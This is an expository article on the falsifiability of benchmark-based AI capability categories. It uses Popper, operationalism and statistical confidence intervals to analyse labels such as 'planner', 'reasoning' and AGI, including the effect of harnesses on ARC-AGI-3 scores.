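# Falsifiability of benchmark-based capability categories for AI systems

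## Benchmarks, scores and capability categories

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A capability category is a label that sorts systems by what people say they can do, such as "reasoning", "expert-level" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Developers and commentators often apply these labels based on benchmark scores. A score is easy to check because anyone with access to the model and the test can rerun the test and count the right answers. It is much less clear what observation would count against the claim that the model can reason. If no observation could, the claim is not falsifiable.

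AI benchmarks began as a response to vague claims. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) trace benchmarking to DARPA, the US defense research agency, which funded much early work on AI. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within months or years but had come nowhere near delivering them. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, under which it set concrete problems, released data for building models, and scored the models on data their builders had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that language model researchers have returned to claims about general capabilities, now based on benchmark scores.

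### The parts of a benchmark and what a score reports

A predictive benchmark has four parts: a task, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an old benchmark for image recognition, the task is to identify which digit from 0 to 9 appears in a small grayscale picture. The dataset is a collection of handwritten digits, with one portion for training models and another for evaluating them. The metric is accuracy, and the leaderboard ranks models by it. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved. Benchmarks for language models usually have no training portion, because the models are already trained.

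Researchers who build a benchmark also say what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, separates the "phenomenon" of interest from the task and metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to solve grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric is exact match with the answer key, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The benchmark's builders hope the word problems will reveal this reasoning, which, unlike the problems themselves, cannot be inspected directly.

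The arithmetic behind a score is simple. Take a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and let ℓ be the error on a single item (0 if the answer is right, 1 if it is wrong). The empirical error is the average over the items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Accuracy is one minus the error rate. A score of 82% therefore means that, in one particular run, the system's outputs matched the scoring key on 82% of the benchmark's items. It does not measure how the system would perform on other items or how it arrived at its answers.

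A benchmark score should be reported with the harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize, an organization that builds puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the maximum effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6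 Sol. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness at a particular effort setting, although headlines usually name only the model.

### From a score to a label

An invented example shows how a score becomes a label. Suppose someone builds a benchmark of 500 written planning problems, such as routing three delivery vans or ordering the steps of a renovation. A program marks an answer correct if the plan reaches the stated goal and breaks none of the stated constraints. Any system that scores at least 80%, or 400 items, is labeled a "planner". A system that gets 412 items right, or 82.4%, earns the label, but it remains open how much else we can conclude about the system from that result.

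Very little follows from a benchmark score alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Bolder inferences need more assumptions. They cite the psychometrician Michael Kane's comparison of the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge. The argument fails if any step fails, just as a bridge has to close if one span fails.

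The shortest inference is from these 500 items to similar ones. Statisticians write its target as the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error over the whole population from which the items came. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify this inference: the test items must be independent of the model, which fails if, for instance, they were in its training data; they must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items like them.

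If the 500 items are independent draws, the standard error of the invented system's score is about 1.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for its generalized accuracy runs from roughly 79% to 86%. The system scored above 80% on the benchmark, but its accuracy on planning problems of the same kind may be below 80%. The same problem arises with real models. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of work it published by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

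Random sampling was nearly as rare, at 17.1%. Without some care in sampling, it is hard to say which population the items represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

Keeping a benchmark independent of the model is even harder. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model might have encountered some of the older flaws before, so they built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the new version, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from 100% is large, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so it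 doesn't show how much prior exposure raised the original score.

Another inference is from a score on one benchmark to scores on others that test the same thing. The best evidence on this comes from ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka review a series of studies in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet or applied its models to other image collections. In one rebuilt version that followed the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. In another study, 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on different classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings carry over to other benchmarks much better than absolute scores do. This is a problem for a category like "planner", which is defined by an absolute score. If planning benchmarks behave as ImageNet did, a system that clears 80% on one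 could easily miss it on another while remaining the best system on both.

Even if the score does carry over, one still has to show, largely by conceptual argument, that the benchmarks capture the task people have in mind. ImageNet's official metric counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer was counted as fully correct, which is an odd standard for recognizing pictures. In the planning benchmark, all the constraints are written down, so it misses a large part of ordinary planning, which is noticing constraints that nobody has mentioned.

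So far the inference concerns performance. To speak of a capability is usually to say more, namely that the system has some general ability which explains its results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which one can measure directly, from a construct, which one cannot. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion and supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator. Intelligence is a construct, and arithmetic accuracy does little to support the claim that the model has it. For constructs Freiesleben and Zezulka require, on top of everything so far, a theory that spells out what the construct is and how it relates to others, and test data that represent the behavior the theory connects with it. (How well a test measures its construct is the matter of construct validity.)

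Without such a theory, it is hard to exclude rival explanations of a good score. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists several in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a NeurIPS 2025 keynote. A model may have seen the test items, or items close enough to interpolate from, or it may exploit an accidental regularity in the data. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models a set of grid puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "outside", and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. These are older models, and a stated rule is an imperfect guide to how a system solved a puzzle. Still, the experiment shows how two solvers can get the same item right for different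 reasons, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

The last steps are to set a cut-off score and name the category. A cut-off of 80% puts a system with 400 right answers in the category and one with 399 outside it, on the assumption that the cut-off marks an important difference. The name matters more, because a reader who learns that a system is a "planner" will expect it to do things that the 500 items never tested. An ascription is a statement that a particular system belongs to the category. A projection is a prediction that someone draws from an ascription about behavior outside the benchmark, for example that the system could run a warehouse's delivery schedule. People want the label so that they can make projections, but the scoring rule does not include any.

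### The categories in use

The labels that people give to real systems fall into several kinds, and they lean on benchmarks to different degrees.

Ability labels name something that a system can do. "Reasoning" is the most common, and 18.5% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed set out to measure it. OpenAI's launch page for Astra groups three scores, all from the ARC-AGI series, under the heading "Abstract reasoning". Such labels often lack a settled meaning. Where benchmark builders defined what they were testing, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested.

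A level label such as "human-level" or "graduate-level" compares a system with people, so its meaning depends on which people and what they did. ARC Prize is unusually explicit about both. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took as its baseline the median number of moves among those who finished each level of a game. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96.0% of levels. "Expert" claims are harder to define precisely. Stanford HAI warns against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from a model's success on olympiad problems, since expertise also involves adaptability and much else that the problems leave out. The conclusion may still be true on other grounds. Astra, for instance, gave evidence of mathematical expertise outside any benchmark when it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime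 numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

Economic labels refer to work that people pay for. OpenAI's charter describes the company's goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes as its definition of AGI. Applying this definition requires knowing what counts as most work and how well people do it, and no single benchmark provides that information. Developers also use looser labels. OpenAI called Astra a step change in "professional work" and listed results as far apart as 41.4% on one benchmark and 95.9% on another under the heading "Professional".

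Safety threshold labels carry obligations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. A system that reaches High must have safeguards. According to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Critical in cybersecurity means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This definition describes what a model could do but sets no pass mark. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI cited expert assessments as well as internal evaluations, and concluded only that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra. By the September launch, it had decided that Astra met the threshold.

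AGI is the broadest label, and it has more than one definition. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition concerns learning and does not mention economic value. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. ARC Prize did not call the model AGI, although it had just saturated ARC Prize's benchmark.

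### What could count against "planner"

All of these labels raise a difficulty that is easiest to see in the invented one. If a delivery firm used the system with 412 right answers and it could not produce a workable schedule for an ordinary week, a critic would say that it was never a planner. Its developer could reply that the label requires 80% on the 500 items and that the system scored 82.4%. If another system scored 79% and then scheduled the same firm's vans without trouble for a year, a skeptic could cite the same rule to deny that it was a planner.

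Two things might be wrong in these cases. A system might have been put in the wrong category, perhaps because the test items had leaked into its training data or the scoring program had a fault. Or the classification might be correct by the rule but the category a poor one, because knowing that a system is a "planner" doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next. Which observation, if any, would show that "planner" is a bad category, or that a system was wrongly called one?

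## Which statements about a category can be refuted

A definition, a prediction about a warehouse and a forecast about 2028 may all use the word "planner", but they differ in which observations, if any, would count against them. The usual way of sorting such statements comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to distinguish the claims of empirical science from those of mathematics, metaphysics and pseudoscience.

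### Popper's criterion

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) argues that a statement belongs to empirical science if and only if it is falsifiable, meaning that at least one possible "basic statement" contradicts it. A basic statement reports a particular event that someone could conceivably observe. A basic statement that contradicts a theory is a potential falsifier of that theory, and it need not be true. For example, "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it contradicts the report that a black swan stood in front of a certain statue in Vienna between 10 and 11 o'clock on the morning of May 16, 1934, even though no such swan stood there.

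Some statements have no potential falsifiers. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of a book first published in 1934, Popper gives the example "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which is compatible with any weather. Another of his examples is the theory that all human actions are selfish. This theory might well be false, but no observed act contradicts it, because a believer can suppose a hidden selfish motive behind any act of generosity.

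Observations can refute a universal statement but cannot prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans proves it. An existential statement, which asserts only that something exists, can be verified but not refuted. Popper imagines someone who claims that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. One successful performance would verify the claim, but a thousand failures would not refute it, because the performers may have left out some essential detail each time. This difference matters for AI because people who assert a capability and people who deny it often make statements of opposite forms.

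Falsifiability in this sense is purely a matter of logic. Whether anyone can conclusively refute a theory is a separate question. Popper held that nobody ever can, because the experimenter may have made a mistake and a defender can always adjust an assumption. He complained that critics who confused the two questions had produced an entire literature.

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) makes the common complaint that claims of general capability in language models are contested but "hard to conclusively disprove". Every claim in empirical science is hard to disprove conclusively. The complaint becomes serious if claims of general capability have no potential falsifiers at all. The paper cites evidence that models generalize poorly to later periods and to other tasks. This evidence contradicts a claim of general capability only if whoever made the claim meant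 it to cover later periods and other tasks.

### Five kinds of statement about planners

The definition in the invented example, "a planner is a system that scores at least 80% on these 500 items", has no potential falsifiers because it proposes a way to use a word, and no test result contradicts a proposal. It is an operational definition, one that identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. An empirical claim can become a definition without any change in its wording. Popper describes someone who is shown a black swan and replies that it cannot be a swan because whiteness is essential to swans. For that person, "all swans are white" has lost its potential falsifiers. "Planners score at least 80%" can change in the same way. It is a prediction if people identify planners by other means, such as their record at delivery firms, but it is true by definition if the score is what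 makes a system a planner.

An ascription, such as "M is a planner", concerns one system. Under the definition above, it is easy to test, since a count of 412 right answers verifies it and a recount of 399 would refute it. It is harder to refute when the speaker means more than the score. If "M is a planner" means that M can plan, it comes close to an existential statement that M plans well with some harness, some prompt and some amount of effort. A critic who reports a failure has tried only one combination. For example, a critic who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with the Standard harness would have badly underestimated the model. An ascription that specifies the harness, the effort setting and the tasks has clear potential falsifiers.

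"Planners can run a warehouse's delivery schedule" is a projection. If it means that every planner can, it is universal, and a potential falsifier is a report that some system scored at least 80% and then failed to run a schedule. The logic is that of modus tollens. Let T be the projection, A the other assumptions behind a test (that the warehouse's data were correct, for instance) and P the predicted result:

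If (T ∧ A) → P, and P is false, then T ∧ A is false.

So a failed prediction shows that T or something in A is wrong, and finding out which is a problem of its own.

If "can" in this projection means only that a planner will succeed at some point under some conditions, no number of failures can refute it. A developer could instead say that any planner will produce a workable schedule for a depot of up to 20 vans, within an hour, in every week of a three-month trial. Removing the 20-van limit would make the projection riskier still, since failures at larger depots would also count against it. Popper held that a scientific statement conveys more information the more it prohibits, and by this standard the projection without the limit would also tell a customer more.

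Capability labels often reach the public without any prediction of what a model with given benchmark scores will do in use. Saxon and colleagues discuss an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline did not offer, for which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. They presume that the chatbot used a GPT model and note that GPT-3.5 had come close to the best results of its time on a large set of general benchmarks. One could blame the failure on poor rule-following if the chatbot's instructions contained the rules for such discounts, or on poor common sense if they only listed the discounts it could offer. The incident was a good reason not to rely on the scores, but it refuted no claim about either capability unless someone had stated beforehand that a model with those scores would follow an airline's policy.

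A dated forecast, such as "a planner will exist by 2028", is an existential statement with a deadline. Without the deadline, a single planner would verify it, but no amount of waiting would refute it. The deadline makes it false if nobody has built a planner by the end of 2028 (or by the start, since the wording allows either reading). A company might still have an unreleased system that meets the standard, so a forecaster who wants a clear result should predict that a planner will be publicly verified by a specific day. Some dated forecasts have failed, including early ones about machine translation.

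Detail can also make an existential claim testable. Chemists had reason to think element 72 existed, but they found it, and named it hafnium, only after Niels Bohr had predicted several of its properties. For AI, this means describing the system as well as the category. Someone could build a model to test the claim "A model of this design, trained on this much data, will be a planner."

The last claim, "no language model will ever be a planner", is an impossibility claim and covers every language model, past or future. One language model with 400 right answers would refute it, and if the system with 412 is a language model, it already has. No number of failed models could verify it. The optimist's claim that some language model will be a planner one day is its negation, and no single observation could refute that. This difference in falsifiability is not evidence about which claim is true.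 A narrower claim, that no language model released before 2026 is a planner, covers a finite list of systems, so testing all of them could in principle settle it either way.

Skeptics can also make a claim of this form untestable. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot acquire understanding from a language model's training objective alone. Saxon and colleagues call this argument axiomatic. The claim "no language model understands" is falsifiable only if its defenders would accept some behavior from a language model as understanding. The opposite claim is also untestable if its defenders blame every failure on bad prompting.

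### Whether a category can be falsifiable at all

One might object that all five are statements that use the category, so refuting them doesn't refute the category itself. The objection is correct, and some people take it to end the discussion. Only a statement can contradict an observation report, and "planner", like "swan", names a class and asserts nothing on its own. On this view, it is a mistake to complain that AGI is an unfalsifiable concept, because it makes sense to ask only whether a theory or a prediction is falsifiable. Popper treats science as a system of statements, not of concepts, so his criterion doesn't apply to a bare category. Vagueness is a different complaint. If nobody can tell whether a system is an AGI, forecasts about AGI will be hard to test, but the remedy is a clearer definition.

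The descriptor argument is sound, but it omits the reason people introduce words like "planner". A report that a system got 412 items right doesn't need the word. People use it because they expect planners to have other things in common, and those expectations are projections, which can fail. If enough of them fail, the word still can't be refuted, but there is no longer much reason to use it.

When a theory is refuted, scientists may drop its terms or keep them. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Popper lists Lavoisier's refutation of this theory among the refutations that led to new science. No experiment contradicted the word "phlogiston", but chemists had no use for the word once the theory had failed. Atoms, as Popper points out, were indivisible by definition for more than two thousand years. When J. J. Thomson recognized the electron in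 1897 as a particle smaller than an atom, physicists gave up the indivisibility but kept the word "atom", because so much else that they said about atoms still held.

Evidence could lead people to keep the category "planner" or abandon it. If systems above 80% turned out to be poor at delivery schedules but reliable at ordering the steps of a renovation, people might keep the category and expect less of it. If systems above 80% did no better than those below it at anything outside the benchmark, the category would be useless, however carefully its builders had defined it. No single observation would show this, but a series of failed projections, each separately testable, could.

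Popper defended his own criterion in much the same way. He presented it as a proposal for a convention and said that the only rational way to argue for it is to analyze its consequences and show how fruitful they are. A capability category is also a convention, and its fruitfulness lies largely in the predictions it supports. The weakness of this reply is that a defender can disown each failed prediction by saying it was never part of what "planner" meant. Popper demanded that anyone who advances a theory as empirical be able to say under what conditions they would regard it as falsified. The same demand is reasonable for a category, and its builders can meet it by writing down the predictions before anyone tests them.

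### "Some AGIs pass" and "all AGIs pass"

It isn't always clear which kind of statement someone has made. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, offers a battery of tests, similar to those psychologists give to people, on which a score of 100% marks an AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%. If the 100% criterion is purely a stipulation, no observation could refute it. But one can also read it as a claim about AGIs that people could recognize in some other way, and then it might mean either that some AGIs will score 100% or that all of them will.

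One AGI with a lower score would refute "all AGIs score 100%", and such a system is easy to imagine. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, wolf-like aliens are individually no cleverer than wolves, but a pack of four or five that exchange thoughts by sound is a person. An AI built this way might do badly on a test designed for single minds. An AI that keeps its memories in an external store might also do badly, because the testers switch off external tools when they test long-term memory. These imagined systems show only that the claim is falsifiable. To refute it, someone would have to find or build such a system and establish, without using the test, that it is an AGI.

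"Some AGIs score 100%" is much safer from refutation and much less useful. One AGI with a perfect score would verify it, but even if every machine generally recognized as an AGI had failed the test, that would not refute it, because a later one might pass.

People usually want to infer from a perfect score that a system is an AGI, but neither of these claims supports that inference. It requires that only AGIs score 100%. Saxon and colleagues give a counterexample for exams in general, in which a studious scholar and a paper answer key both score 100%. For any test with fixed items, a stored list of the answers refutes "only AGIs pass" unless the rules of the test exclude it. The definition "a system is an AGI if and only if it scores 100%" combines the "all" claim with the "only" claim, so anyone with an independent idea of what an AGI is could criticize it by pointing to an AGI that fails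 or to a system that passes without being one.

### Statistical claims

Many claims about capabilities are statistical, and these do not fit Popper's criterion neatly. Suppose a system's generalized accuracy (its accuracy on all items of the same kind) is exactly 80%. On a benchmark of 500 independently drawn items, the system could still get every item wrong. The probability of this is 0.2⁵⁰⁰, which is tiny but greater than zero, so neither a score of 0% nor any other finite set of results logically contradicts the claim that the system's generalized accuracy is 80%.

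Scientists deal with this by making it a rule to treat a statistical claim as refuted if the results would be very improbable were the claim true, and if other people can reproduce them. Popper gives an example from physics. In J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, the positive charge was spread through the whole atom, and physicists expected alpha particles fired at thin gold leaf to pass through, with some deflection at most. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden found that about one particle in 20,000 bounced back. Popper points out that this was not logically impossible on Thomson's model. But it happened with statistical regularity, and Ernest Rutherford, who had accepted the model, replaced it with one in which the atom has a nucleus.

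The same reasoning applies to a benchmark score. Suppose another system gets 410 of the 500 planning items right, or 82%. The standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.0172, or about 1.7 percentage points,

and going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78.6% to 85.4%. Roughly speaking, the interval contains the values of generalized accuracy that the score does not refute. It includes 79% as well as 84%, so the score refutes neither the claim that the system's generalized accuracy is at least 80% nor the claim that it is lower. The system is a planner if the label concerns only these 500 items, but the question is still open if it concerns all such problems.

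We can also work out which scores would have settled it. Suppose the testers agree to reject a claim if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time were the claim true. A system with a generalized accuracy of exactly 80% gets 400 of the 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 8.9 items. Under this rule, a score of 384 or lower refutes the claim that generalized accuracy is at least 80%, and a score of 416 or higher refutes the claim that it is 80% or less. Any score from 385 to 415, including 410 and the original "planner" score of 412, refutes neither claim. A larger benchmark would help, because with about 1,420 items the whole 95% interval for a score of 82% lies above 80%.

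The 5% figure is a convention that allows some mistakes. If testers apply the rule to 20 systems whose generalized accuracy is exactly 80%, they should expect to conclude wrongly that about one of them falls short. They therefore have good reason to repeat a surprising result on fresh items before acting on it.

Projections are often statistical as well, since few customers expect a perfect record. One bad week refutes "planners produce a workable schedule every week" but not "planners produce one in at least 95% of weeks". If the weeks are independent, a system that succeeds in exactly 95% of weeks has a 40% chance of at least one bad week in ten. Its chance of three or more is about 1%, so three bad weeks in ten would count as a refutation by the 5% rule.

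A forecast that gives a probability is harder to refute. "There is a 70% chance that a planner will exist by the end of 2028" is compatible with either outcome, and only a record of many forecasts can count against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and only two happen, the forecaster looks badly wrong, because two or fewer would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the probabilities were right and the events independent. But the events in AI forecasts are seldom independent. An unexpected jump or stall in progress can affect all ten events at once, so the record is weaker evidence against the forecaster than the 0.2% suggests.

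## Categories defined by the test itself

Fresh items and repeated trials can refute a claim about planning problems in general. They have no bearing on a developer who says that "planner" means a system that scores at least 80% on these 500 items and means nothing else. It is tempting to conclude that benchmark labels lie beyond the reach of evidence. The argument runs as follows, with B standing for the benchmark:

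1. "Planner" means "system that passes B".
2. So "whatever passes B is a planner" is true by definition.
3. A statement that is true by definition has no potential falsifiers.
4. So no evidence can count against the label "planner".

The steps of the argument are sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because it concerns the label, which people use in many sentences besides its definition. Probably few people use "planner" or "reasoning" to mean only a test result, though several scientists have recommended something close to this for good reasons.

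### Definition by procedure

In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a serious starting point, though people now tend to quote it as a joke at psychology's expense. He conceded that the definition was narrow and expected later research to widen it, and he wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word.

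Four years later, Bridgman (1927) gave the idea a general form in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, where he held that any concept is "synonymous" with a corresponding set of operations. On this view, we know what length is once we know how to lay a rod along an object and count how many times it fits. Bridgman was a physicist who studied matter under extreme pressure, and measurement was a practical problem for him. Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) that Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges broke down, so he had to devise new measures before he could say what pressure he had reached.

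Bridgman also wanted to spare physicists another shock like relativity. Newton had defined absolute time by its properties, as something that flows evenly regardless of anything external, and physicists found nothing in nature with those properties. Bridgman concluded that the term is meaningless because no procedure measures absolute time. If physicists defined every concept by a procedure, he thought, they would run "no danger of having to revise" their attitude toward nature.

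So Bridgman welcomed a form of the immunity that troubles critics of benchmark labels. In return, he accepted that a concept has no meaning outside the range in which someone can carry out its operations, and that a statement about anything beyond that range is an extrapolation that only later experiments can justify. A developer who followed him strictly could call a system a planner but could not recommend it to a delivery firm on that basis alone.

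Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which Turing considered too unclear to discuss, with the question of whether a machine could do well in an imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Readers often take the paper to define thinking by this test, but Turing granted that a machine might think in its own way and still lose. He held only that this possibility was no cause for concern if a machine played well. He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Unlike a definition, that prediction could be tested against evidence.

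### Hempel's objections

By the mid-twentieth century, most philosophers had rejected operational definitions as a general account of meaning. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that his talk of synonymy went too far when taken out of context. Carl Hempel's criticism is the most useful for thinking about benchmarks.

Bridgman held that each measurement procedure strictly defines its own concept, so length measured with a rod and length measured by timing a beam of light are two different concepts. One of Hempel's objections, made in 1966, was that this rule would produce endless concepts of length, temperature and everything else. According to Chang in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel thought Bridgman's caution would defeat one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of what we observe.

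Hempel also argued that scientists develop their concepts and theories together, and often have to change a concept's original operational criteria as they learn more. For example, the second was long defined as 1/86,400 of an average solar day. Under that definition the average day could never get longer, because it always contained 86,400 seconds. Yet astronomers had strong evidence that the Earth's rotation was slowing. Although the definition could not be refuted, physicists dropped it in the 1960s because it had become a nuisance, and defined the second first by the Earth's orbit and then by the radiation of cesium atoms.

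A further problem is one of logic. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed it in the 1930s, and Hempel later applied Carnap's solution to operational definitions. Suppose we write T(x) for "x has taken benchmark B" and P(x) for "x got at least 400 items right", and define a planner as anything that passes if it takes the test:

Planner(x) ↔ (T(x) → P(x))

In standard logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. A bicycle has never taken B, so by this definition it is a planner. Carnap's remedy was to make the definition partial:

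T(x) → (Planner(x) ↔ P(x))

Now the label applies only to systems that have taken the test, and bicycles remain unclassified. This has an interesting consequence if people add another test, B′, with its own T′ and P′, as a criterion for the same word. The two partial definitions together imply

(T(x) ∧ T′(x)) → (P(x) ↔ P′(x)),

which means that any system that takes both tests either passes both or fails both. That is a factual claim, and one system that passes B and fails B′ would refute it. A category with a single test is safe from evidence in a way that a category with two tests is not.

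### What remains open to refutation

Even when a single test defines a category, the claim that a system belongs to it can still be false, because the system can fail the test. A label that required a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have been false of every model that ARC Prize tested in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%.

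The definition of "passes B" also matters. If a system needs only 400 matches with the answer key, one that memorized the key is a planner. If the matches must be on items the system has never seen, evidence of a leak refutes the claim that it is a planner. The organizers of ARC's puzzle competitions take the stricter approach. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they report state-of-the-art scores only on task sets that they keep wholly or partly private, to reduce the risk that a model has seen the tasks or that its developers have tuned it to them.

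People want to know whether B is a good test of planning, but the definition removes that question. Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the point that if a measurement method fully defines a concept, the method is automatically valid. This validity is of little use to a benchmark builder, since a spelling test would be an equally valid test of planning if someone defined planning by it.

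Bridgman complained about a similar circle in physics. Physicists had calculated the electron's diameter as 10⁻¹³ cm by solving the field equations of electrodynamics, so they had no independent measure of length with which to check whether the equations held at that scale. Chang reads this complaint as a concern for what Popper called empirical content, the class of a theory's potential falsifiers. The more things scientists can measure independently, the more relations they can test. If we have a system's score on B, its record at delivery firms and an expert's rating of its plans, we can compare them in three pairs. If we then define the expert's rating as the score on B, only one pair is left to compare, and we can't detect that loss by looking at the scores.

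The kilns of Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century English potter, were so hot that mercury boiled and glass melted, so ordinary thermometers didn't work in them. Wedgwood made his own scale based on how much pieces of clay shrank in the heat, with zero set at red heat. A reading could hardly be wrong as a report of how much a piece of clay had shrunk. But people wanted to know how hot the kilns were in familiar terms, and Wedgwood converted his readings to Fahrenheit, which gave 21,877°F for one of his furnaces.

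The converted scale could be wrong, and the chemist John Daniell showed that it was. He pointed out that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat. Melting it takes too little extra fuel and air to justify Wedgwood's figure, which put silver's melting point at about four and a half times red heat. (Silver in fact melts at about 1,763°F.) Daniell could see this without a better thermometer, using rough knowledge of fire and metal that didn't depend on the clay. A planning score can be criticized in the same way once a developer converts it into a statement about what a firm can expect from its vans.

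### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Applying Bridgman's rule about procedures to AI has an awkward result. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six effort settings, each with the Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
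| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Strictly speaking, these twelve procedures define twelve concepts. If the label "reasoner" required a score of at least 80%, Astra would belong to six of the categories and not to the other six. The comparison most people made, 62.7% against 99.9%, changes both the harness and the effort setting. With both harnesses at the high effort setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%.

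Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name for several procedures if they give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever more than one applies. The two harnesses test the same model on the same games, but their results differ by 35.9 to 80.5 percentage points, so by his standard the results need separate names. ARC Prize reached a similar view. It wrote that the Standard harness is for comparing models through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter is for finding out how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

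Harness labels are easily lost when scores are reported. OpenAI announced at Astra's launch that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" at 99.9%, and The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column, although part of that jump comes from a change of harness. With the Standard harness in both cases, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The gap between harnesses has since narrowed a little. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the Standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

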